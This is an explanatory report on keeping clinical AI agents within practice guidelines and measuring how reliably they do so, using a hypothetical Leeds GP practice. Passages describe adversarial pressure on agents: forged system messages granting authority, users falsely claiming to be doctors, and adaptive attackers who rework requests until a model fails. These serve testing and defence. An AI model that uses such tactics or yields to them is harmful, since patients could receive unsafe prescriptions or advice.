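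Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls deployers "operators". The constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026 lets operators restrict what Claude does, but lists protections for users that operators can't remove. Claude should tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere, and direct them to emergency services when someone's life is at risk. So if the Leeds practice ran its agent on Claude and told it to discuss only sore throats, the agent should still respond to the husband's chest pain.

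These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but they don't guarantee that behavior, so a deployer has to test the protections as well as its own rules.

### A new allergy

Suppose the boy's FeverPAIN score is 4 and the agent is about to draft penicillin. His mother then writes that he came out in hives after taking amoxicillin last month. The practice's records list no allergies.

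Her message ranks below the system prompt, but the two don't conflict. She has reported her son's allergy, which the practice's own rules should take into account. The agent should stop drafting penicillin, record what she reported and pass the case to a doctor. A model trained to resist any user message that changes its planned answer would continue with the penicillin and could injure her son.

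The agent doesn't need to know whether she is right about the allergy. If she is mistaken, the boy may wait for a doctor or get a different antibiotic, but if the agent ignores a correct warning, he could have a serious reaction. When the records list an allergy and she says it was a mistake, the same reasoning means a doctor should check her claim before the agent acts on it. She may well be right, because children often lose the allergy label after testing, but acting on her claim would remove a protection.

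So the agent needs a policy for each kind of fact, based on what would happen if the fact were false. An instruction hierarchy can't provide that policy, because both statements come from the same person and therefore have the same rank.

### A user who claims to be a physician

In the next case, the mother of the girl with a score of 1 writes that she is a GP and wants the agent to draft an antibiotic prescription. The agent has no way to tell whether she is a doctor or a parent who has guessed that the claim might help.

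Under the ranking, she is a user, so the practice's rule prevails. That happens to be the right result here, even if she really is a GP, because her qualification doesn't make her the girl's doctor or give her authority over the practice's agent. If she wants to prescribe, she has to do it under her own registration and outside this conversation.

Her claim might still be useful. The agent can explain the guideline in more technical language, which does no harm if the claim is false. It could also note that a self-described GP had examined the girl's throat, so that the practice's doctor can decide how much weight to give her findings. But it should not agree to anything because of a claim of expertise that it would refuse to another parent.

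The ranking works less well in a hospital where doctors and patients use the same agent, because both write in the user's part of the input, even though a doctor may be entitled to see or do things that a patient isn't. The hospital's software can solve this by checking the doctor's login and putting the verified role in the developer's part, where the user can't edit it. Guo and colleagues tested attacks in which a user's message contains a forged system message granting the attacker authority, and their training made the model more resistant to them. This resistance is a useful second defence, but the software should be what verifies who has logged in.

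### A real physician and a new protocol

The last case is harder. A doctor has logged in to a hospital's agent, and the software has verified her role. She says that the hospital changed its sore-throat protocol this morning and that the agent should now treat children with a score of 3, but the system prompt still contains the old threshold.

She may be right, since NHS England made this change in December 2022. If she is, and the agent sticks to the higher-ranking instruction, it will give outdated advice on the day when the new advice matters most. But if it accepts her statement, it will apply a rule it hasn't seen. She might have misread an email, or the change might apply only to the emergency department. A verified login shows who she is, but not that she has the authority to change the hospital's protocol or has described the change accurately.

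Like the mother who reported her son's allergy, the doctor is stating a fact that would change the answer. The mother is a good source of information about her son, but the doctor's claim is about the rule itself. If the agent accepted claims about its rules from the conversation, any user could replace a rule by saying it had changed, without ever telling the agent to disobey it.

The agent should therefore tell her which edition it has, when that edition took effect, and that it can't confirm the change, without insisting that she is wrong. She can still prescribe under the new protocol on her own judgement, because the agent's rules limit only what the agent does. The agent can also alert whoever maintains its rules, who may correct them within minutes if the hospital did change its protocol and somebody forgot to update the software.

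### Updating rules through an authenticated channel

A hospital needs a way to change its agent's rules outside the conversation. It can use an authenticated channel, which accepts updates only from people whose identity and authority the software has checked. This could be a page in the hospital's administration system that only the clinical lead and a deputy can edit.

Like the documents in a guideline collection, each update should record where it applies and when it starts and expires. It should also identify the rule it replaces. The software can then put the new rule in the system prompt or load it into the rule executor, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the rule is valid.

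Checking takes time, and some changes are urgent. The hospital could let one authorised person make a rule stricter immediately, for example to stop the agent from drafting prescriptions for a recalled drug, but require a second person to approve any change that allows more treatment. A stricter rule can still harm patients, though. A delay in lowering the threshold for prescribing antibiotics during a strep outbreak could also be dangerous, so the second person has to be reachable at weekends.

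Authentication proves where an update came from, but it can't detect that a clinical lead typed the wrong threshold. The hospital still has to run its test patients through the new rule before releasing it.

The hospital may release a new threshold partway through a conversation, after the agent has given the doctor the old one. The software can insert the new rule the next time it calls the model, but the agent's earlier replies, with the old number, remain in the input. The system prompt should state that the new edition of the guidelines replaces anything earlier in the conversation, and the agent should tell the doctor that its previous answer is out of date.

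## What "regardless of user input" means and how it can be measured

Controlling who can change an agent's rules doesn't ensure that the agent follows them in conversation. A company selling an agent to the Leeds practice might claim that the agent follows NICE guidance "regardless of user input". That could mean that its average rate of compliance is high with ordinary patients, or that no message could make it break a rule. The practice would need very different evidence for each interpretation.

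### The claim written out

Call the setting *c*, the rules that apply there *R(c)*, and everything the user contributes over a whole conversation *u*. The class of inputs that the claim covers is *U*. The claim is then:

for every u in U, the agent's behaviour in c satisfies R(c)

User input has to mean the whole conversation, because an agent can refuse a request for an antibiotic three times and then draft the prescription after the fourth message. Behaviour includes tool use as well as text, so an agent that tells a mother her daughter doesn't need penicillin but drafts a prescription for it anyway has broken the rule.

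The agent can apply the rules only to the facts it has. Suppose a father invents a fever and pus on the tonsils to raise his daughter's FeverPAIN score to 4. If the agent then drafts a prescription, it has applied the rule correctly, although the girl doesn't qualify. A GP on the telephone could make the same mistake. Applying the threshold more strictly won't prevent this, so a practice that wants protection has to add a rule, such as requiring an examination before any prescription.

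Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same messages can lead to different replies. A realistic claim therefore includes a failure probability, ε:

for every u in U, the probability that the behaviour satisfies R(c) is at least 1 − ε

Read literally, "regardless" means ε is zero. A model with ordinary sampling can't meet that standard, because it gives every next token at least a tiny probability. Software can discard the least likely tokens, but a forbidden reply may not contain any of them.

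### Who the users are

The claim becomes stronger as *U* grows, even if its wording stays the same. Each row below adds to the rows above it.

| Inputs added to U | Example at the Leeds practice | What a test has to include |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | A mother describes a fever and a cough | A sample of ordinary conversations |
| Unusual | A grandfather mixes Polish and English, and mentions an immune disorder last | Rare wording, missing facts and odd ordering |
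| Insistent | A parent asks for penicillin four times | Long conversations with repeated pressure |
| Deceptive | A parent claims to be a GP or pastes in a forged guideline | False claims and forged documents |
| Adaptive | Somebody tries 50 versions of a request and builds on the ones that nearly worked | An attacker who sees each reply before trying again |

An agent's average compliance rate depends on how often each kind of user appears in the test. An agent could follow its rules in 99% of a sample of typical conversations that includes no deceptive users, yet fail with every deceptive user. Adaptive attackers choose their inputs according to what the agent does, so there is no natural frequency to sample from. Evaluators need to report how many attempts these attackers had and what they could see.

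The right outcome can also depend on the user. *FraudBench* (2026) tests banking agents against callers who adapt their approach, and the agent may succeed by refusing, escalating or keeping a fraud check in place. A test of medical agents that rewarded completing requests would penalise an agent for refusing a request for an unnecessary antibiotic.

### Averages, consistency and the worst case

A deployer may need to handle two agents differently even when their average success rates are the same. Suppose a developer tests both agents many times on ten scenarios. Agent A succeeds 90% of the time in every scenario, while Agent B always succeeds in nine and always fails in the tenth, perhaps because it never asks whether a child has a weakened immune system.

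| Measurement | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Consistency score | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Chance that four runs all succeed, averaged over scenarios | 66% | 90% |
| Success in the worst scenario | 90% | 0% |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines the consistency score for a scenario with success rate *p* as (2p − 1)², so an agent that always fails scores as well as one that always succeeds. Agent B, for example, is perfectly consistent but dangerous to one group of children. None of the four measurements is a guarantee, because none covers scenarios beyond the ten tested.

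Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks, without adversarial attacks, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because a rare catastrophe may barely change an average. Their separate safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, with a minor violation counting a quarter as much as a severe one. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A practice probably wouldn't accept one penicillin prescription for an allergic child in exchange for avoiding four unnecessary back-up prescriptions, so it would do better to set a separate limit for each kind of violation.

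Feier, Kocaman and colleagues argue in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* that variance and worst-case failures indicate clinical reliability better than the mean score. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. The researchers, who all work for John Snow Labs, gave 11 models 690 medical scenarios, many with misleading or missing details, and scored each response from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 had the third-highest mean, 0.973, but scored 0 on at least one scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the second-lowest mean, 0.887, but never scored below 0.53.

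The mean hides the zero, which matters to any patient whose case resembles that scenario. But a single grading mistake can determine the minimum. The minimum also can't rise as researchers add scenarios, so minimums from tests of different sizes aren't comparable. Low variance doesn't show that a model is good, because a model that is mediocre everywhere has it too. The study also measured variance between scenarios, so it doesn't show whether a model would answer the same scenario differently on another day. The results support reporting the worst failures alongside the mean, but the study didn't measure harm to patients, so it doesn't establish which number predicts harm better. A deployer could learn more from the share of conversations with a dangerous failure and a description of each failure.

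### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the company runs 300 conversations with simulated insistent parents and the agent breaks no rule. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate that would make this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If an agent breaks no rules in testing, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives an approximate upper bound on its failure rate. For 300 clean tests, the bound is 1%, which would mean breaking a rule in 10,000 of every million conversations like those tested. The true number may be far lower, but 300 tests are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean conversations.

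A low failure rate offers less protection against somebody who keeps trying. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

At a 1% failure rate, which the 300 clean tests allow, the chance over 50 attempts is still about 39%.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The 2% might come from one kind of request in 50 that always works. Repeating a failed request would then achieve nothing, but an attacker who tried different kinds would eventually find the one that works. An attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than the formula predicts.

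### When 300 tests amount to ten

Test conversations often aren't independent. A developer can produce 300 of them by writing ten scenarios and having a model reword each one 30 times. An agent that never asks about immune disorders will probably fail all 30 versions of a scenario about one. If none of the ten scenarios involves an immune disorder, rewording them won't reveal the problem.

Statisticians estimate how many independent tests such a collection is worth with this formula:

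effective tests = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of tests, *m* is the number of variants per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between variants, from 0 if their results are independent to 1 if they always pass or fail together. At a correlation of 1, the 300 tests provide only as much information as ten independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate when no test fails is 26% instead of 1%. At 0.5, they are equivalent to about 19 independent tests, and the bound is roughly 14%.

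*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives figures for calculating the size of this effect. Its researchers ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs. Their standard error, calculated across tasks, is 1.9 percentage points, whereas treating all 10,140 runs as independent would have given about 0.5. The runs therefore estimated the average only about as precisely as 600 independent runs would have. Repeated runs still show how consistently an agent handles each task, but new scenarios are more useful for estimating how it will perform with new patients.

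### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used way to measure repeated success. An agent handles requests for an online shop or an airline under a written policy, which includes rules such as which tickets a customer may change. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. Ordinary software then compares the final database with the one correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information.

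The researchers run each task several times, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* runs succeed. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the estimate for one task is the number of ways to choose *k* successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any *k* runs. For nine successes in ten runs and *k* = 4:

C(9, 4) ÷ C(10, 4) = 126 ÷ 210 = 60%

If one of ten runs fails, four runs chosen at random have a 40% chance of including it, so the chance that all four succeed is 60%. Raising the 90% success rate to the fourth power gives 66%, but this method gives slightly too high an estimate on average when there are few runs. The researchers then average the estimates over all tasks. Programmers often use a similarly named measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. It suits code that someone can test before using, but is less suitable here because a patient usually gets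 only one conversation.

In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single run but only about 25% in all eight runs. Newer models do much better. The results below cover τ²-bench, which adds a telecoms company and lets customers use tools too, and harder tests. The τ²-bench figures come from *GRADUS* (2026). *BizAgentBench* (2026) covers business workflows. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) requires agents for a simulated bank to search 698 documents for the policy. The closest medical equivalent is *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), which has 75 tasks involving American insurance approvals and care management, with a handbook of 1,290 documents.

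| Test | Model | One run | Every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (*GRADUS*) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 82% (3 runs) |
| τ²-bench (*GRADUS*) | GPT-5.2 | 86% | 76% (3 runs) |
| *BizAgentBench* | GPT-6 Sol | 61.3% | 40.0% (3 runs) |
| *τ-Knowledge* | Best result for any model | 25.5% | 13.4% (4 runs) |
| *χ-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 18.7% (3 runs) |

If Claude Opus 4.6 had the same 28% chance of success on every medical task, it would have succeeded three times in a row on only about 2% of them. It actually did so on 18.7%, so it completed some tasks reliably and others almost never. A deployer could try to identify the tasks it completes reliably and limit the agent to those.

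Finding the policy was only part of the difficulty in the banking test. Even when Shi and colleagues gave agents the right documents, the best success rate on a single run was 39.7%. Models have improved since, and Qwen3.8 Max now ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, from the same framework, with 51.3%. That score is an average, so it doesn't show how many tasks the agent would complete every time, and that number can be much lower. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), GPT-5-mini attempted each of 200 τ²-bench tasks 50 times. It succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 123 of those tasks.

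Any weakness in the grading also weakens pass^k. Yao and colleagues note that an agent could violate their policy by returning a customer's order without asking for confirmation, and still pass because the database ends up correct. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such violations affect scores when agents audit hospital records. Sixteen systems reached the right verdict in 65.3% to 76.1% of cases. Their scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points when the researchers stopped counting right verdicts reached through prohibited shortcuts.

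A pass-or-fail grade can also hide different treatment for the same patient. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran two small models five times on each of 50 tasks that could involve ordering tests or drugs. At a setting with substantial randomness, Llama-3.1-8B ordered something in at least one run of 43 tasks, and its orders varied between runs in all 43. In 26 of those tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 22, all five runs failed, so the grade didn't show the differences. Larger models may be more consistent, and this one passed only 18% of its runs. Removing the randomness made runs exactly repeatable on the researchers' equipment, but the orders could still be wrong, and they could still change if a patient changed one word.

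### Checking the simulated patient and the judge

Few developers can recruit thousands of real patients to argue with an agent, so most use a language model to play the patient. The results depend partly on how convincingly the model plays this role. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians audited 32 simulated conversations with a GP agent. They judged 96.9% of the patient's messages consistent with the medical record and 93.8% realistic. The patient kept to its assigned personality, such as vague or disoriented, in 87.5% of conversations.

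The first figure counts greetings and other messages with no medical content as consistent, so the rate for medical messages may be lower. The personality figure is more relevant to a claim about difficult users. If a patient who is supposed to be confused answers clearly, the test is too easy, and the agent may pass without having dealt with a confused patient.

A stronger check is to replace the simulated users with people and keep the tasks, agent and grading the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does this on 165 τ-bench tasks. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also uses τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones. Neither study involves patients, but a frightened parent is probably harder to simulate than a customer returning a purchase. A practice could compare its simulated parents' messages with anonymised messages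 from real parents, then repeat a small part of the test with volunteers.

Model judges need a similar check, especially for the failures they miss. The judge in the *BMJ Best Practice* study caught only 69% of the answers that physicians had marked down. If a judge caught the same share of rule violations and found none in 300 conversations, the upper bound on the violation rate would rise from 1% to about 1.4%.

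That calculation assumes that the judge misses violations at random. In the study by Feier and colleagues, human reviewers checked about 10% of the responses and found that the automated judge tended to overrate sympathetic replies that left out a safety step. Running more conversations won't reveal violations that the judge consistently misses. Clinicians should therefore review a sample of the passes as well as the failures, especially where the user was distressed.

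### What a fixed test misses

A developer who writes every test message in advance can't base any of them on the agent's replies. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attacker that chooses each move after seeing the model's last reply. The attacker started with medical exam questions that each model had answered correctly and, over up to five rounds, added distractions, misleading cues or other changes. About 94% of the correct answers became wrong. If the rounds were independent, a 43% chance of failure in each of five rounds would be enough to produce that result.

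The experiment shows why a score on fixed questions can't support a claim about people who adapt. The 94% doesn't estimate how often patients would mislead a medical agent, though. Some of the changes produced a different question, for example by asking which treatment is not the best, and others inserted physically impossible measurements.

Fixed tests also lose value as developers use them. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed one agent's results because its worked examples contained questions from the test. A deployer can cause a similar problem without leaking test questions. If the Leeds practice finds five failures in its 300 conversations, rewrites the system prompt until all 300 pass, and then reports a failure rate below 1%, the calculation no longer holds. The practice needs 300 conversations that it did not use in the rewriting.

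### What can be guaranteed

Testing can measure a model's failure rate for a class of users, but it can't guarantee how the model will respond to every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token messages, which is too many to test, and nobody knows how to prove from a large model's parameters how it will respond to all of them.

Ordinary software can guarantee that a rule is followed when the user's words have no effect on its decision. Suppose the practice's prescribing tool reads a child's date of birth from the medical record and rejects any draft prescription for a child under five. A programmer can confirm that this holds for every possible conversation by reading a few lines of code. *τ-bench* has some rules that its software enforces and others that the agent must apply itself. The software rejects a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile,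 but the agent has to work out the baggage allowance, and the software accepts whatever number the agent enters.

| Promise at the Leeds practice | What it depends on | What the practice can claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never sends a prescription | Its tools can only create drafts | A guarantee |
| The agent never drafts a prescription for an under-five | The age check | A guarantee, if the date of birth is right |
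| The permitted decisions match the extracted facts | The rule executor | A guarantee, once someone has tested all 256 combinations |
| The extracted facts match what the parent wrote | The model | A measured rate |
| The explanation matches the decision | The model | A measured rate |
| The agent recognises an emergency and directs the family to 999 | The model | A measured rate |

These guarantees assume that the software works as written and that the agent has no other way to prescribe. The practice can inspect both, but not every message a parent might send.

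Software can more easily guarantee that an agent obeys a prohibition than that it fulfils a duty. An agent without a tool for sending prescriptions can't send one, but removing a tool can't make it notice that a child is struggling to breathe. The practice can guarantee that a notice about 999 appears above every conversation, but there is only some probability that the agent will recognise the emergency from a mother's own words.

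An honest claim about the parts that depend on the model includes the users, the number of tests and the version. The company could say that in 300 independently written conversations with insistent parents, its agent, running a named model and system prompt, never drafted an antibiotic prescription for a child scoring 0 or 1. That result puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 1%. A new model or prompt would need a new test, but the age check would still hold unless someone changed the software around it.

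## Honest users who describe their case in unexpected ways

An agent can give advice that contradicts its guideline even when the user doesn't press or deceive it. Suppose a grandmother writes to the Leeds practice about a seven-year-old with a sore throat. Most of her message is about the school play, his cough and his runny nose. Near the end, she mentions that he "took his transplant tablets with a bit of toast". Those tablets suppress his immune system, which puts him at high risk of complications, so NICE's score thresholds don't apply to him. But the agent calculates a FeverPAIN score of 1 and tells her that he doesn't need an antibiotic.

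This is a trigger failure, in which the agent has the right rule but doesn't recognise that the patient meets its condition. If a tester asked how to treat a child with a weakened immune system, the agent would answer correctly. A rule executor wouldn't prevent the mistake, because it would rely on the model's classification of the boy as not at high risk. An instruction hierarchy wouldn't help either, because the grandmother's message doesn't conflict with the practice's instructions.

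### The same facts in three voices

Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, tested how much the way a patient tells their story affects a model's answer. They took 1,000 cases from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of American medical licensing exams, and had a Gemini model retell each one in three voices. The clinical voice resembled a doctor's notes, the socioeconomic voice described the illness through money worries and work, and the cultural voice used family, tradition and bodily metaphor. A separate model call checked that each retelling kept every original fact, and the researchers regenerated any that failed.

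They then gave all the retellings to 12 open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, which a hospital could run on its own computers. Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the socioeconomic voice and 53.1% for the cultural voice. Every model did worse with both patient voices than with the clinical one, and the larger models lost about as much accuracy as the smaller ones.

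In one case, a patient with a form of frontotemporal dementia had no hallucinations. In the cultural voice, he said that he did not see phantoms or spirits. Eight of 11 models then chose Lewy body dementia, in which hallucinations are typical. The models apparently treated the mention of spirits as a symptom, even though he had denied seeing them.

The voices differed in more than wording. The patient retellings were over twice as long, often added details and gave the age as a number only about half the time. The generating model also used a more random setting for them. In 84 socioeconomic retellings, the model pasted the whole original case after the story, and accuracy on these was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinical voice. Missing facts can't explain that gap, but added details might.

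Stronger models may cope better. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked how urgently each patient needed care. Answers were acceptable 81.8% of the time with the original exam-style prompts and 78.7% with patient-style messages. When the models had to answer the patient-style messages with a single letter, the figure rose to 84.4%. The patients' wording was therefore probably not the main obstacle, and some of the apparent drop came from converting free-text advice into one of four grades.

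A doctor checked these rewrites before the test and found that eight of the 60 had changed the urgency or content of the case, so the researchers replaced those eight. Singh and colleagues relied mainly on an automated check. Three physicians also reviewed 300 of their retellings and found no missing or altered facts.

### Typing errors and tone

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered questions from a medical forum on Reddit and patients' messages about cancer care. They gave these to four models, including GPT-4, and recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage the problem at home. Models sometimes change their advice when they receive the same message twice, so the researchers counted only how much more often the advice changed when the message was altered.

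| Change to the message | Extra changes in self-care advice | Extra cases of wrongly advising self-care |
|---|---|---|
| More colourful language | 12.9 points | 5.9 points |
| More uncertain language | 9.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Typing errors | 7.0 points | 1.8 points |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 points | 3.1 points |
| All lower case | 6.0 points | 4.6 points |

The last three rows are better evidence that presentation alone matters, because simple software made those edits. A language model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the tone and could have altered a symptom. It also labelled all the replies, although it was one of the four models being tested. Clinicians' reference answers covered only some of the cases, so the error rates are less certain than they appear in the table.

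In *Sense and Sensitivity*, an overlapping team (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tone tests on newer models and added physicians for comparison, but did not test typing errors. GPT-4o was about as accurate as the physicians on unaltered messages, at 91.7% against 90.5%, but colourful language lowered its accuracy by 10.1 points. To exclude rewrites that might have changed the medical content, the researchers then looked only at cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the change. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed, partly because the researchers had selected cases where most physicians' recommendations stayed the same.

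Altered messages led to less care in the first study but tended to increase unnecessary care in the second, so a deployer can't correct for these errors by making its agent a little more cautious. The typing results still need independent replication on current models.

### When the emergency list is already in the prompt

These studies asked models for medical judgements without giving them a rule to apply. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing trigger failure, because every prompt contained the triage rules and a list of emergency symptoms. It used 3,153 real WhatsApp messages sent to a maternal health organisation in India, and the model had to label each one as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell.

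Many people in India type their own language in Roman letters, and about four in five of the Hindi messages were written this way. The table shows how four of the strongest models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled messages that human annotators had marked as emergencies.

| Model's label | English | Native script | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
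| Non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Insufficient information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |

Even in English, the models failed to recognise almost a third of emergencies when given the symptom list. Some of these misses are debatable, because the annotators had instructions to choose "emergency" when in doubt. Romanisation barely changed the share of emergencies that the models recognised, but it made them more likely to call an emergency too vague and less likely to dismiss it. Calling it too vague is the safer mistake if the agent then asks a question.

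The models failed for different reasons in different languages. Khullar and colleagues used a model to judge the reasoning that Qwen3-32B wrote for its wrong answers to romanised messages. According to the judge, Qwen3-32B had misinterpreted the message in 74% of the Telugu errors, whereas in 73% of the Hindi errors it had interpreted the message correctly but still chosen the wrong label. Better translation would help with the Telugu errors but would leave most of the Hindi ones.

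*Designing Beyond Language* (2025) includes reports from patient navigators, who help people use the health system, that regional differences in Spanish sometimes caused misunderstandings. An agent that treats Spanish as one language when translating may cause similar misunderstandings.

### Facts lost between the user and the model

A model can't take account of a symptom the user doesn't mention, even if it understands everything the user writes. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios to act out. Each participant had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain that choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

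The models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when the researchers gave them the full scenarios, but participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. Participants without an assigned model, who mostly used search engines or trusted websites, identified relevant conditions more often. All four groups chose the right level of care about equally often, and most people in each group chose the wrong one.

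In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, so much of the loss of information occurred before or during the model's reply. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and users mentioned further symptoms later in just seven of those 16. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described symptoms of a type of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave a British user part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

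The second loss occurred because users often left a correct condition out of their answers after the model had mentioned it. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of the suggestions were right, so users had to pick out the correct one themselves. This matters a great deal when an agent tells a parent to call 999, because the parent has to notice the advice and act on it, and less when the agent can pass the case to a doctor itself.

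Bean and colleagues ran the study in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out illnesses they did not have. But using simulated patients instead would have hidden the problem. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people found difficult.

The order in which facts arrive can also affect an agent's decisions. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tests emergency triage as information arrives piece by piece. Jumbling the order lowered Claude's performance early in a case, but the difference had almost disappeared once Claude had all the information. An agent should therefore read the grandmother's whole message and get answers to its questions before it decides.

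### Asking for the missing facts

An obvious remedy is for the agent to ask about any condition in the rule that the user hasn't mentioned. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary Gemini model with a version that the researchers had trained to ask for context. In a randomised comparison, 130 people used both for their own health questions and rated the second as more helpful and better tailored to them. The researchers measured satisfaction and preference, so the study doesn't establish that the answers were more accurate.

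Where the agent puts its questions also matters. In an earlier round of interviews, the questions were scattered through long answers, and only one of ten people answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others thought they were rhetorical. In another round, the agent asked its questions before giving any advice, and all ten people answered.

Asking more questions doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which tests models on simulated consultations, longer interviews barely improved diagnosis compared with a short one. One simulated patient with low health literacy talked about eating too much salt, and the model suggested general stomach and bowel problems. When a more health-literate version of the same patient described rapid weight gain and swelling, the model asked the crucial question, whether she was breathless when lying down. The first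 patient needed that question more, but her description didn't prompt the model to ask it.

The agent should therefore take its questions from the rule. Before applying the FeverPAIN thresholds, the Leeds agent should always check for a high risk of complications, whatever the story suggests. It also has to use words that people understand. If it asks whether the boy is immunosuppressed, his grandmother may say no because she doesn't know the term, and the agent will record a false answer that looks certain. She could easily say whether he takes any medicine every day or has had a transplant.

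### Rewriting the story or filling in a form

Developers can also change the text that the model reasons from. Singh and colleagues compared several ways of doing this. The table shows average accuracy for the 11 models that could carry out all of them.

| Method | Clinical voice | Patient voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 points |
| Ignore how the patient speaks | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 points |
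| Ignore it and reason step by step | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 points |
| Fill in a fixed form first | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 points |
| Rewrite as a clinical case first | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 points |

Telling the model to ignore the patient's way of speaking narrowed the accuracy gap between the clinical voice and the patient voices, but only because accuracy fell for the clinical voice. Rewriting the story before the model answered halved the gap and improved accuracy for the patient voices. Some of that gain came from giving the model the exam's original question along with the rewrite.

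The models also invented details when rewriting. In 34% of rewrites of the patient voices, they stated an age that the patient hadn't given, and half of those ages were wrong by at least eight years. At the Leeds practice, such a mistake could put a four-year-old above the age limit for passing a case to a doctor. The practice should take the age from the medical record and keep the parent's message beside any rewrite.

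The fixed form lost information because it had no dedicated field for some details, such as remedies the patient had tried. But in the MedDEx tests, a form built around one guideline's conditions did much better than a free-text summary, though the summary version also had to work out the cancer stage without software. A form is more likely to work when its fields match the conditions in the rule and it has space for anything else the patient says.

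A rewrite can mislead the doctor as well as the model. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians who read model-written summaries recommended self-care over 30% more often than those who read the original cases. A doctor reviewing the Leeds agent's drafts could wrongly recommend self-care if the summary omitted the transplant tablets.

### Confirming facts with the user

The agent could also show the user the facts it has extracted before it applies the rule. It might tell the grandmother that it has recorded a cough, a runny nose and no regular medicines, and ask her to correct anything that is wrong. She would probably notice the last item. None of these studies tested this step separately, so its effect on errors is unknown. *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026) gives a similar example, with a single invented patient,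 in which a model helps the patient redraft a question about acne treatment to include important safety information.

Confirmation works best for facts that the user knows and the model might have misread, such as an age or a daily medicine. It works less well for facts that need clinical judgement, since a parent who mistook a white coating for pus will confirm the mistake. The list also has to be short and separate from the advice, or people may skip it as they skipped the questions in long answers.

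### When a required fact stays unknown

Sometimes the user can't answer. The grandmother may not know what the tablets are for, and the boy's mother may be at work. Software that records "unknown" separately from "no", as VerClin does, can stop the agent from taking a missing answer as a sign that the boy is low-risk. The agent can then check the medical record or pass the case to a doctor.

Khullar and colleagues tested a related approach that used a second model call instead of a human. If the model labelled a message "insufficient information", the software sent it back with instructions to convert the text to native script and reason through it. For romanised messages, this raised the share of emergencies that GPT-4o caught from 64.3% to 69.3%. Applying the same instructions to every message lowered the share to 51.7%, so the extra step helped only when the first answer was uncertain.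 The approach still missed emergencies that the model had confidently labelled as non-urgent, because the software did not send those messages back.

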